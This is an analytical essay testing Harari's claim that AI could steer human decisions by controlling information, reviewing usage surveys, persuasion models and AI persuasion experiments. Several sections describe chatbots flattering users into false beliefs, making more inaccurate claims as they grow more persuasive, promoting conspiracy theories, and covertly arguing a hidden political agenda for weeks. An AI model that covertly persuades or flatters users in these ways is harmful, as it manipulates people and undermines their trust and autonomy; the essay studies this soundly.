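Chatbots have spread very fast. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). The two figures can't be added because many people use both services, and OpenAI counts weekly users while Alphabet counts monthly ones. Someone who wants a birthday poem also counts the same as someone who asks whether a war is justified, so the figures measure reach but not control.

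Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that 38% of people in a nine-country survey had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered only six countries, so some of the increase may come from the change of sample.

News is a much smaller part of this. In the 48-market survey, 10% used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called them their main source. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It did not grow over the year in Britain or the United States, according to Tobitt (2026). A separate survey from the media regulator Ofcom found wider use in Britain, with one in five people using AI to access news, though the BBC still dominates (Ponsford, 2026).

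People who get news from chatbots often want explanations. The Reuters Institute found that 42% of them ask follow-up questions about the news, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask whether a source is reliable. The questions about reliability matter most for Harari's argument, because using an AI to decide which newspaper to believe affects how people read everything else, including articles that humans wrote. In the same survey, 44% of chatbot users said they trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

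In the 2023 essay that introduced the AI "oracle", Harari asked why anyone would search the web or read a newspaper when they could ask it instead. The surveys give some support to this as a forecast of where young people are heading, but they don't show that most people live this way yet. Among those who use chatbots for news, 24% say they go to chatbots first for most things, which is about 2% of everyone surveyed. Even these people can choose between competing chatbots, but Harari's argument requires only that each person rely on one adviser and rarely check it, even if no single company wins. That would already be a problem if the main advisers tended to give similar answers.

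Chatbots also make many mistakes about news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports on a test that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and judged the answers. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major errors such as invented details or outdated facts. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

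The test is more than a year old, and the assistants were already improving. In answers that the BBC judged, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study to 37%, according to the EBU's full report. The judges worked for news organisations that compete with chatbots for readers. The results would also be easier to interpret alongside an error rate for human explanations, such as those of a well-informed friend.

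An assistant can make errors without controlling people. If it gives one user the wrong election date and another the wrong name for a minister, it misleads both but does not move the public in any particular direction. An adviser can also steer people with true statements alone. The EBU study measured reliability, so even a much better score would not show whether people had handed over control.

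Sometimes a chatbot passes on somebody else's attempt at control. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported that Reporters Without Borders had found chatbots repeating material from sanctioned Russian state media. The control in that case belongs to people in Moscow, just as it belongs to a chatbot's owner when the owner adjusts its answers. Chatbots can also make propaganda less effective. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) described a test in which the broadcaster NPR and the rating firm NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to point out that such claims were false.

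### The religion on Moltbook

Harari also predicted in 2023 that we might see the first religions whose holy texts come from a non-human intelligence. One seemed to appear on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents were posting about "Crustafarianism", a religion based on crustaceans and the way they shed their shells. Others wrote manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread around the world, and Elon Musk called the site the very early stages of the singularity, the point at which AI progress would run beyond human control.

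Humans soon turned out to be heavily involved in Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how security researchers at Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but they belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media found that people could also post directly as any agent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents and describes Moltbook as a society without human users, but the open database makes that description hard to accept.

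Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read and post. An agent left alone should therefore post at a steady rhythm, which an owner will interrupt by telling it to post. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. If the gaps average four hours and typically vary by one hour, the result is 0.25. Of 9,838 agents, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counted as influenced by humans. The rest were unclear.

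The exact percentages call for some caution, because an agent may post irregularly due to a technical fault, and an owner who tells it when to post may still leave the content to the AI. Li's main check is a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Li argues that the human-influenced agents came back first, since 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours had irregular timing. But Li also attributes a high share of regular posters in the days after the restart to agents running on their own that resumed before their owners did, and it is hard to see how both explanations can be right.

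Other researchers were less confident that anyone could tell human-prompted posts from autonomous ones. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public data alone cannot show how far humans prompted Crustafarianism and similar trends. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) could not verify that all the posts came from autonomous agents. Li traced the Crustafarian religion to a post of 29 January, from an account with irregular timing, that read, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Li thinks the humour points to a human author. None of the six trends Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

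If an AI did write every word of it, Crustafarianism would partly fulfil Harari's forecast, because a religion's founding text would have a non-human author. But in Harari's theory, stories matter because they get large numbers of strangers to cooperate, and there was little cooperation on Moltbook. When one agent commented on another's post, the other returned the comment in only about 1% of cases, against 20% to 30% in human social networks. Nearly 94% of comments were direct replies to a post, so few discussions went any further. Harari was also writing about texts that people would revere, and these studies looked only at what agents posted. Even among the agents, interest faded quickly. Crustafarianism appeared in 0.51% of posts before the shutdown and 0.18% afterwards.

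## How control of information becomes control of decisions

Even if AI wrote, selected and explained most of what people read, people would still vote, sign contracts and sentence criminals. Premise 3 is that whoever controls the information can steer those decisions anyway. Economists have described two ways this can happen to sensible people, but some evolutionary psychologists think people are much harder to steer than the premise implies.

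### The right to decide and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over it. The top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions below them propose.

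In the model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects. The projects look alike at first and at least one would be a disaster, so neither of them would pick blindly. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability *p*, and the subordinate does so with probability *q*. A boss who knows picks the project that is best for her, worth *B*. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes the project that he likes best, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far his choice also suits her. She could refuse, but then she would get nothing, so she approves. If neither knows, nothing happens. Leaving aside the cost of her time, her expected gain is

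*pB* + (1 − *p*)*qαB*.

Suppose the boss is so busy that she understands one matter in ten, while the subordinate understands nine in ten, and *α* is 0.6. She makes the choice in 10% of cases and he effectively makes it in 81%, although she could legally overrule him at any time. If *B* is 100, she gains 58.6 on average. If she turned down every proposal she did not understand, she would gain only 10. She therefore does better by following him, even though she loses 40 each time he proposes his favourite project.

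The boss also has less reason to check a good subordinate than a bad one. Finding out for herself is worth (1 − *qα*)*B*. If *q* and *α* are both 0.5, that is 75% of *B*, but if both are 0.9, it is only 19%. Most people treat a good doctor this way, and they are usually right to. This becomes a problem if *α* falls later, because by then the boss has stopped checking. In the model she knows *α*, but someone who takes advice from a chatbot has to guess it.

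In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate's power is limited because the boss follows his proposals only if he is much better informed than she is and their aims do not conflict too much. If some of his proposals might harm her, she can refuse to approve any proposal until he shows her evidence that it would not. An adviser with real authority can keep part of the benefit for himself, but he cannot openly ruin the person he advises.

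As an example of this kind of power, Harari cited internal Facebook research in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, estimating that 53% of the videos people watched in Myanmar had started through autoplay. Viewers could stop any video, but a ranking program had chosen about half of what they watched. Harari argues that the hatred the program promoted contributed to the massacres of the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017. The autoplay figure alone cannot establish that, since letting a video run is a much smaller decision than taking part in violence.

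### Advisers that make people stop learning

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI to this model. An employer has a human employee, such as a lorry driver or a hiring manager, and an AI that finds the best project for the employer with probability *p*. The AI does this without effort, but the employee has to work to find anything out. When the AI has the final say, the employee's knowledge matters only if the AI fails, so a better AI gives the employee less reason to make an effort. Athey and her co-authors call this falling "asleep at the wheel". In the simplest numerical case, the two chances of finding the answer add up to one, so when the AI's rises from 50% to 90%, the employee's falls from 50% to 10%.

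The employer can end up worse off with an AI than without one. If the employee wants exactly what the employer wants, the AI that succeeds half the time leads to the right choice in 75% of cases, because the employee finds the right answer in half of the cases where the AI fails. Without the AI, the employee in this example would have found the answer every time. The example assumes an unusually good employee, but the effect doesn't depend on such extreme numbers. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may do better with an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or even with one whose suggestions the employee dislikes, because either would keep the employee alert.

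The AI in this model is on the employer's side, so the employer loses some human effort but no control. Premise 3 needs an AI in the subordinate's position, one that knows far more than the person it advises and, because of its training or its owner's business, favours choices that only partly suit that person. The two effects would then reinforce each other. People would follow the AI because it knew more, and they would learn less because they followed it, which would make following it even more sensible the next time. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2017), a set of slides on the same subject, considers what happens if people's judgement gets worse as they have to watch over more kinds of situation. Beyond some point, machine authority replaces human oversight, even if nobody deceives anyone.

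### Tiberius on Capri

In *Nexus*, Harari describes how the Roman emperor Tiberius lost real authority to a subordinate, Sejanus. The previous emperor, Augustus, had split command of the Praetorian Guard, the imperial bodyguard, between two prefects so that neither would become too powerful, but Tiberius made Sejanus sole commander. Sejanus kept reporting plots against the emperor, many of them invented, until Tiberius distrusted nearly everyone else. He then persuaded Tiberius to move to the island of Capri. Harari quotes the historian Tacitus, who explained that soldiers carried most of the letters there, so Sejanus could control both the emperor's mail and his visitors. Tiberius still had all the powers of an emperor, but he based his decisions on information from Sejanus, who got rid of his opponents by accusing them of treason.

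Eventually somebody, perhaps the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia, smuggled a letter past the guards. Tiberius secretly won over Macro, who commanded Rome's fire brigade and night watch, and Macro removed Sejanus from power. Harari adds that Macro had Tiberius killed a few years later, though ancient writers disagree about how the emperor died.

Harari then imagines the same thing happening to a dictator in 2050. The dictator's security algorithm wakes him at four in the morning to report that the defence minister will have him murdered within the hour, and asks for permission to strike first. Explaining the evidence would take a couple of weeks, so the dictator must either risk being murdered or kill whomever the algorithm names. Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the factors that give subordinates real authority, because it leaves the boss no time to investigate.

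Sejanus is a good example of what control over a single channel of information can do, but his power also came from commanding a guard that Tiberius had expanded to 12,000 men. Even after Tiberius learned the truth, he needed Macro's men to save him. The story also suggests that control over a single channel is fragile, since one letter ended it.

Harari told Gardels that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while powerful subordinates murdered, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He concludes that dictators have the most to fear from AI. According to Spotmedia, he thinks that an AI that learned to manipulate the American president might still meet resistance from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media. These checks would protect the country less if senators, judges and editors all got their information from the same two or three AI advisers.

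### How to persuade a judge who reasons perfectly

Tiberius was frightened and isolated, and Sejanus lied to him. But *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that someone can steer a decision even when the person making it is perfectly rational, hears no lies and knows that the other side is trying to influence her.

In one example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. An investigator wants as many convictions as possible. He must report his results truthfully, but he chooses whom to summon, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts.

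Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation uncovers the whole truth, she convicts only the 30% who are guilty. The investigator can get more convictions with a less accurate test, one that comes out "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows exactly how the test works. When it comes out "guilty", she correctly puts the probability of guilt at 30 in 60, or one half, and convicts. When it comes out "innocent", she knows the defendant is innocent. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

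| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Complete | 30 | 100 |
| Designed to get convictions | 60 | 70 |

No investigation could make this judge convict more than 60 people. She convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least one half, so at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, and only 30 people are guilty. Evidence can make a rational person more confident in some cases and less confident in others, but her beliefs must average out to her initial belief. Here, the judge ends up assigning a 50% probability of guilt in 60% of cases and 0% in the other 40%, which averages to her initial 30%. If she convicted in more than 60% of cases, the average would exceed 30%, because she must assign at least a 50% probability of guilt each time she convicts.

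A stricter judge is harder to exploit. If she required a probability of 90%, at least nine in ten of the people she convicted would have to be guilty, so the investigator could get at most 33 convictions, barely more than he would get by revealing the truth. The method also depends on a threshold. If a donor gives a charity one euro for every percentage point of confidence in it, no choice of evidence will raise his average donation, because it cannot raise his average confidence. Many important decisions do have thresholds, though, such as whether to vote for a candidate or sign a contract.

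The investigator also has to know what the judge believes. If the judge in the first example thought that 29% of defendants were guilty instead of 30%, the same test would raise her belief in a defendant's guilt to only 48.8%, and she would acquit everyone. A careful investigator would therefore use a somewhat more accurate test than the ideal one and accept fewer convictions. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025) studies an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants and has to work out the rest from that. An AI that talks to someone every day is in a better position than this prosecutor, because that person keeps telling it what they think.

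In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post on what the model implies for AI, the economist Tadepalli doubts that anyone could list all the possible states of the world for most real decisions. A trial has two, guilty and innocent, but someone deciding whether to change careers faces countless possibilities. Everyday decisions therefore have no equivalent of the exact 60% figure. The reasoning behind it applies more generally, because anyone who decides what to find out can influence a decision without saying anything false.

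### When the judge does not know the rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that no other way of communicating with a rational judge would benefit the investigator more. But Kamenica (2019) points out that the theory applies to decision makers who understand how the information was produced. Almost no one who uses a search engine or a chatbot understands how its answers are produced.

If the judge wrongly believes that the investigation always uncovers the truth, an investigator willing to lie can report "guilty" every time and get 100 convictions out of 100. The judge's beliefs no longer average out to 30%, so the limit disappears. She might become suspicious if she kept count, since she expects only 30 guilty defendants. But an investigator who reported exactly 30 defendants as guilty would pass that check and could still choose which 30 people went to prison.

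Someone who controls information can influence decisions without lying. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between a perfectly rational user and a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to agree with whatever the user says. In one version, the chatbot can state only true facts. In each round it chooses between two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.

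Suppose that vaccines are safe but the user keeps expressing doubts, and the chatbot mentions a worrying fact whenever it has one. Each of its two facts has a 40% chance of being worrying, so the chance that at least one is worrying is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A user who thinks that the chatbot picks its facts at random expects 40% of them to be worrying if vaccines are safe and 60% if they are dangerous. She sees 64% and concludes that vaccines are dangerous. If she starts from even odds, she needs only twelve more worrying facts than reassuring ones to become 99% certain of this false conclusion.

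If she knew that the chatbot always looked for worrying facts, she would expect it to present one 64% of the time if vaccines were safe and 84% of the time if they were dangerous, so in the long run she would reach the right answer. Chandra's group also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but had to work out how often it was. These users became certain of false beliefs less often, but some still did, even when the chatbot could state only facts.

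These simulations involved no people, so they can show only that good reasoning is not a complete defence. The chatbot pushed simulated users towards the truth or away from it depending on what they said first, rather than promoting one particular conclusion. Moving a whole population in one direction would require something to select facts with the same bias for everyone, as a newspaper editor can and the maker of a widely used AI could.

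People often know that a source is only partly reliable. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a central bank that sometimes follows its official reporting rule and sometimes publishes whatever the country's leader wants. A firm deciding how much to invest can't tell which has happened. Suppose the judge is in the same position, and knows that in some share of cases the investigator gives in to pressure and reports "guilty" regardless of the evidence. If that share is no more than three in seven, he can still get the same 60 convictions out of 100 as if he never gave in, by using a more accurate test in the other cases. Above that share, she can't rely on any report of guilt, so she acquits everyone. A source known to be partly unreliable can therefore still have a large influence on decisions, as long as it is reliable often enough.

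### Why people are not easily fooled

The judge's only defence is arithmetic, but real people are also suspicious. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* that evolution made them so. If listening did people more harm than good, natural selection would have favoured those who ignored others, and speakers would have had no reason to talk. Humans still talk, so listeners must benefit on average, even though speakers could often gain by lying. Sperber and his colleagues explain this by **epistemic vigilance**, the mental habits by which people check who is speaking and whether a message is plausible before they accept it. Even young children prefer to learn from someone who has been right before.

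Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, developed the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He compares people taking in information to omnivores, which have to be open to new foods but careful about poison. He argues that people who are tired or distracted fall back on what they already think, which makes them stubborn rather than gullible. This contradicts the common idea that people believe whatever they hear unless they make an effort to doubt it. He cites research finding that Nazi radio propaganda worked where antisemitism was already strong and could backfire where it was weak.

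Mercier also separates what people say they believe from what they do. In 2016, many Americans said they believed a rumour that a Washington pizzeria was the centre of a child abuse ring. One man went there with a gun to free the children. Nearly all the others made no such attempt, although anyone really convinced would surely have done something. Mercier concludes that people easily accept false beliefs that have no consequences for them, but examine beliefs much more carefully when they would have to act on them.

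Mercier's theory is a serious objection to premise 3, which is about decisions. It fits the many historical cases in which expensive propaganda achieved little, and it gives reason to doubt that a machine could persuade a nation to act against its interests merely by writing well. The theory predicts that people will resist most strongly when they distrust the speaker, find the message implausible and have something to lose, but only experiments can show how far AI changes what people believe and do.

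### A source that has earned its trust

An AI adviser might face none of these three obstacles. Vigilance, as Sperber and his co-authors describe it, makes people cautious about bad sources and lets them rely on good ones. Someone who has received correct answers from an assistant for two years has good reason to place some trust in it, and nobody has to fool them into doing so.

The requirement that listeners benefit is also weaker than it sounds. The judge reaches 70 correct verdicts out of 100 with no investigation and 70 with the one designed to get convictions, so she gains nothing by listening. If the investigator instead uses a slightly better test, which wrongly implicates 40% of innocent defendants rather than 43%, he gets 58 convictions and she reaches 72 correct verdicts. She now benefits from listening and should continue, although a complete investigation would have given her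 100 correct verdicts, and she would need a second investigator to discover what she is missing. Evolution could have made people very good at avoiding advisers who leave them worse off than no advice at all without protecting them from an adviser like this one.

People may also trust an AI on questions that its good record doesn't cover. They find out quickly whether a chatbot has fixed their spreadsheet or found the right train, but they may never find out whether it recommended the best pension or gave a fair account of a tax reform. They are likely to carry their trust over from the first kind of question to the second. Tacitus gives a similar example. When the roof of a cave fell in while the emperor Tiberius was dining there, Sejanus shielded him with his own body, and afterwards Tiberius trusted his advice even when it was ruinous. The rescue was good evidence of Sejanus's courage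 but little evidence that he was telling the truth about plots.

Mercier argues that trusting people has an advantage over distrusting them, because those who trust the wrong person learn from it, while those who never trust anyone don't find out what they have missed. Someone can learn this way when a friend fails to repay a loan. But the mortgage customer who is told only three of ten facts, all of them true, can't learn from the experience because nothing ever reveals the other seven.

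Suspicion alone may not be enough either. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, that he was trapped in a false universe. The transcripts show that he eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering him, but his delusion still deepened. A single case can't show how common this is, and Mercier could reply that the vast majority of users never believe anything so strange.

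Plausibility checks should still protect people from advice that clearly contradicts what they know, but they offer much less protection in close decisions. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge is exactly undecided between the two verdicts when she convicts, so convicting doesn't seem absurd to her. Many elections are close, and so are many choices between two job applicants or two suppliers. An adviser that influenced only close decisions could still have a large effect if it advised hundreds of millions of people and always leaned the same way.

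People could protect themselves from manipulation by giving all arguments less weight, but they would then learn less from good arguments, including those of other people. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* considers a future in which AI persuades far better than the most skilled humans but is not reliably truthful. A convincing argument is normally a reason to believe its conclusion, but it is much less of a reason if AI can produce a convincing argument for anything. Similarly, the red colour of a wall is no longer a reason to think it is painted red once you know that a red lamp is shining on it. People who discounted arguments in this way would have to rely more on the speaker's track record, and many of them might find that an AI had the best one.

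## How far AI can change what people believe and do

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes proposed two thresholds for dangerous AI persuasion. In the test for the higher one, which she called highly competent persuasion, an ordinary person is warned that an AI may lie, manipulate and show fake videos, then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI has a charismatic animated face. It passes if there is about an even chance that the person ends up trusting it more than other sources of information and would still choose it over those sources for the next few days.

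The lower threshold, moderately competent persuasion, gives the AI months instead of one meeting. Barnes described two ways an AI could reach it. A companion would reach it if about half of its users bonded emotionally with it and it then influenced their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, with somebody else choosing the opinions. An assistant would reach it if it were so reliable on matters its users can check that about half of them trusted it over their friends on matters they can't check. Those users would also let it filter their news and would find it hard to switch to another product.

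Barnes thought the evidence was mixed on whether advertising and propaganda work. She also expected that people had evolved to be hard to manipulate in a short conversation with someone they don't trust, much as the theory of epistemic vigilance predicts. Friends and partners probably influence people far more, and AI could give everyone that kind of attention. Researchers have since tested short conversations many times but have studied long relationships much less.

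### Nine minutes with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in Britain to chat with one of 19 language models, which argued for a fixed position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about 9 points further towards the model's position than a control group. Those who had disagreed at the start moved by about 15 points. A shift of that size would take someone from mild opposition (40) to mild support (55), but someone who started at 10 would still be firmly opposed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept between 36% and 42% of the change.

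In Hackenburg's experiments, giving the models information about a participant's views and background added less than half a point to their persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will work out each person's weak spots. Telling the models to use moral appeals tuned to the listener worked worse than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. The best instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Argyle et al. (2025) also found little benefit from tailoring messages to individuals. They found little benefit from conversation either, whereas in Hackenburg's much larger experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

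Training for persuasion also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would move the listener. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 to 9 points, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build its own persuasive chatbot without the large companies' safeguards.

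People often hold policy opinions weakly, so changing their support for a candidate is a harder test of persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, their conversations took roughly six minutes and shifted support by nearly 4 points out of 100. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposing voters was around 10 points. The American shift was smaller presumably because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Donald Trump.

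A four-point shift is small for one person but large for a campaign. Lin and colleagues found that the conversations moved people more than video advertisements typically do. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, in experiments with seven models and 19,145 people. The AI shifted views in Lin's experiments even though, as Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, participants knew it would try to persuade them.

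### Persuasion and accuracy

Facts persuade, but in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI usually became less accurate as it became more persuasive. They checked 466,769 claims from the conversations using an AI fact-checker, whose ratings they compared with those of professionals, and rated 81% as accurate. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the AI moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

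The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. A model producing twenty-odd relevant facts in nine minutes probably runs out of good ones and starts using doubtful ones.

Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-wing candidates, though no one had asked for this bias. Vargiu and Nai (2025) warned in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, that AI can spread errors unevenly in this way even when told to stay truthful.

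### AI against debating champions

An AI could be more persuasive than an advertisement but less persuasive than a skilled person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore had people compete with AI at changing minds on ten British policy questions. The competitors included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the questions, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. The competitors also included professional canvassers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The people they tried to convince did not know whether they were chatting with a human or a machine.

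| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then used 54% more checkable claims, but their results improved too little to rule out chance. The AI's effect was about 14 points, compared with an estimated 9.9 for the best of the 275 human persuaders.

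The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It replied in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached champion debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Listeners were bad at noticing which of these points were false. How strongly they suspected the other side of making things up was almost unrelated to how much it had made up. This fits poorly with the theory of epistemic vigilance, at least for policy claims that listeners can't quickly check.

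In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. These results support his prediction if "superhuman" means better than the best people in a typed conversation. They do not establish **superpersuasion**, an ability far beyond that of the most skilled humans. The AI's effect of 14 points was about 40% larger than the best individual's, a clear advantage but not an irresistible one. Persuasiveness also grew slowly with model size. In the 2025 experiments, using ten times as much computing power for training added about 1.6 points, although new training methods sometimes added more.

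These experiments may also miss a different kind of persuasive skill. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that benefits both them and the persuader, then show them true evidence for it. An AI that was superhumanly good at finding such deals could be superhumanly persuasive without deceiving anyone. Experiments that fix the conclusion in advance cannot measure skill at finding deals because they don't let the AI search for one.

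### From opinions to actions

Premise 3 concerns decisions, and people can change their survey answers without changing what they do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested behavior by giving participants a £1 bonus and having an AI or a professional fundraiser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity. They raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over a control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that we may learn little about ordinary donations from such small sums.

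*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with AI increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. Across experiments with 14,779 people, it found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. An AI may therefore change people's opinions without changing their actions, or the reverse. Most of the evidence on AI persuasion concerns opinions, so it supports premise 3 less strongly than its quantity suggests.

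### Conspiracy theories

Mercier's theory implies that people defend beliefs they care about. A 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this on 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 answered that evidence in a short exchange. According to Linch, belief fell by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Later experiments have repeated the result. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.45 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and 0.45 is a large effect for a single conversation.

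AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs, and people who talked to the AI promoting the theory reported more trust in AI afterwards. The truth had no consistent advantage, though large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against the theory.

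Some of the findings are reassuring. A later correction reversed the damage. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 refused to promote them almost every time. Conversations that debunked a theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, while those that promoted one had little. This fits Mercier's view that people accept some false ideas quite easily but are more careful when they have to act on them.

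### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these experiments, people were paid to discuss a subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to Harari's fear of a trusted assistant with a hidden agenda. They built a chatbot service with web search and a voice mode, and had registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks for everyday tasks such as planning trips. Over the next eight weeks, the researchers tried to change some of these voters' opinions about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody.

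The study randomly assigned its 3,160 participants to three groups. In the first, the chatbot secretly argued against the participant's view whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, but the third also had one conversation at the end in which an AI openly argued against the participant's view.

When people's views on a proposed payment of $1,500 a month were counted as votes, the open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the hidden argument had a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

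The open conversation had an effect very similar in size to the 9 to 14 points in Hackenburg's experiments. It moved people by 0.49 on a five-point scale of agreement, or about 12% of the distance from one end to the other. The 21-point figure is larger because it counts people who switched between supporting the payment and not supporting it, and a modest change of opinion can make many people switch if they start close to the dividing line.

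The hidden argument failed mainly because it rarely came up. The researchers chose basic income because it touches on jobs, money and AI, and after five of the eight weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never heard about it. Those who did hear about it moved only about a fifth as far as people in the open conversation. The relevant sentences had a median length of 54 words in total per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

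People who used the biased chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that biased its chatbot would risk losing customers. That may be right, but during the eight weeks this group used the chatbot about as much as the others did, and trusted it just as much.

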